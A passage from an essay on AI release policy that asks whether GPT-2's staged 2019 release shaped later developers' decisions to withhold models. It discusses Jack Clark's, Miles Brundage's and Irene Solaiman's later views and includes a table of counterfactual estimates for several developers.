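Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, looked back in 2024 on the decision to stage GPT-2's release. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes his comparison with the traders' saying that "the market can stay irrational longer than you can stay solvent". Clark meant that someone can be right about a danger but wrong about when it will arrive.

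He did not conclude that every developer should now release models in stages. In an excerpt from *GPT2, Five Years On*, he wrote that he increasingly disagreed with proposals to license AI development or to make it harder to release large open models. Governments rarely give up powers once they have them, he argued, so people should be careful about granting them on the basis of a confident forecast. He was still sure about one recommendation from the GPT-2 announcement, that governments should monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society. (Anthropic has since asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe releases.)

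In 2024, Microsoft withheld VALL-E 2, a system that can imitate a person's voice from three seconds of speech. Clark wrote in issue 377 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that it was "not being released (yet)". The "(yet)" is a small sign that he still regarded release as the normal outcome and withholding as temporary.

Miles Brundage, another of the people behind GPT-2's release, has since left OpenAI and become more critical of it. In March 2025 he accused the company of rewriting the history of its approach to safety, which suggests that OpenAI did not feel bound by its own precedent. Much of the later work of Solaiman, the third, describes the many options between closed and open release, and she signed the Carnegie statement in favour of open release. None of these later positions amounts to a call for every developer to do what OpenAI did with GPT-2.

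### Would developers have restricted their models anyway?

Bicchieri suggests a simple test of whether someone is following a norm. For a person who always tells the truth, the test is to ask whether they would continue if they discovered that everybody else lied. The equivalent question here is what each developer would have done if OpenAI had published the full GPT-2 in February 2019. The answers below are estimates because the question is hypothetical.

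| Developer | Link to GPT-2 | Reason it had anyway | Would it have held back without GPT-2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs, 2019 | Said it was following OpenAI | Perhaps commercial | Probably not |
| Hugging Face, 2019 | Promised to wait for OpenAI | None known | Probably not |
| NVIDIA, 2019 | Only what outsiders report | Sells processors, not models | Probably |
| Facebook, Pluribus, 2019 | None known | Cheating at poker | Probably |
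| Google, Meena, 2020 | None known | Offensive replies | Probably |
| Cohere, from 2021 | Rules similar to those for GPT-3 | Income from access | Yes, perhaps with looser rules |
| Anthropic, Mythos, 2026 | Some of the same people | Tests of hacking skill | Probably |

Most of the developers who mentioned OpenAI's example were small, and most did so in 2019. Lawfare wrote in October of that year that the Grover team had based its decision partly on OpenAI's argument. This overstates the argument's influence, because the team's lead author was more worried about how colleagues would react. He would have had less reason to worry about this if OpenAI had published GPT-2 without a staged release.

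Counting these groups as evidence of GPT-2's influence is also a problem because OpenAI's restrictions had helped prompt some of the models they held back, including Connor Leahy's copy and Grover. Without the staged release, these models might never have existed, so withholding them kept less from the public than it seems.

Solaiman found that developers closed or limited their language models more often after GPT-2, but this does not show that GPT-2 was the cause. In the same years models became far more expensive, better at open-ended conversation and easier to sell, and each of these changes would have given larger companies a reason to restrict them. GPT-3 appeared only a year after GPT-2 and showed that hosted access could make money, so the dates alone cannot separate the influence of the two models.

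The staged release of GPT-2 probably affected OpenAI most. The people who had spent 2019 thinking about misuse could then write rules for GPT-3's customers. Other companies adopted similar rules, and some people who had worked on GPT-2 later helped found Anthropic. If OpenAI had published GPT-2 all at once, the largest language models of the early 2020s would probably still have stayed on company servers, but perhaps with fewer limits on what customers could do with them.
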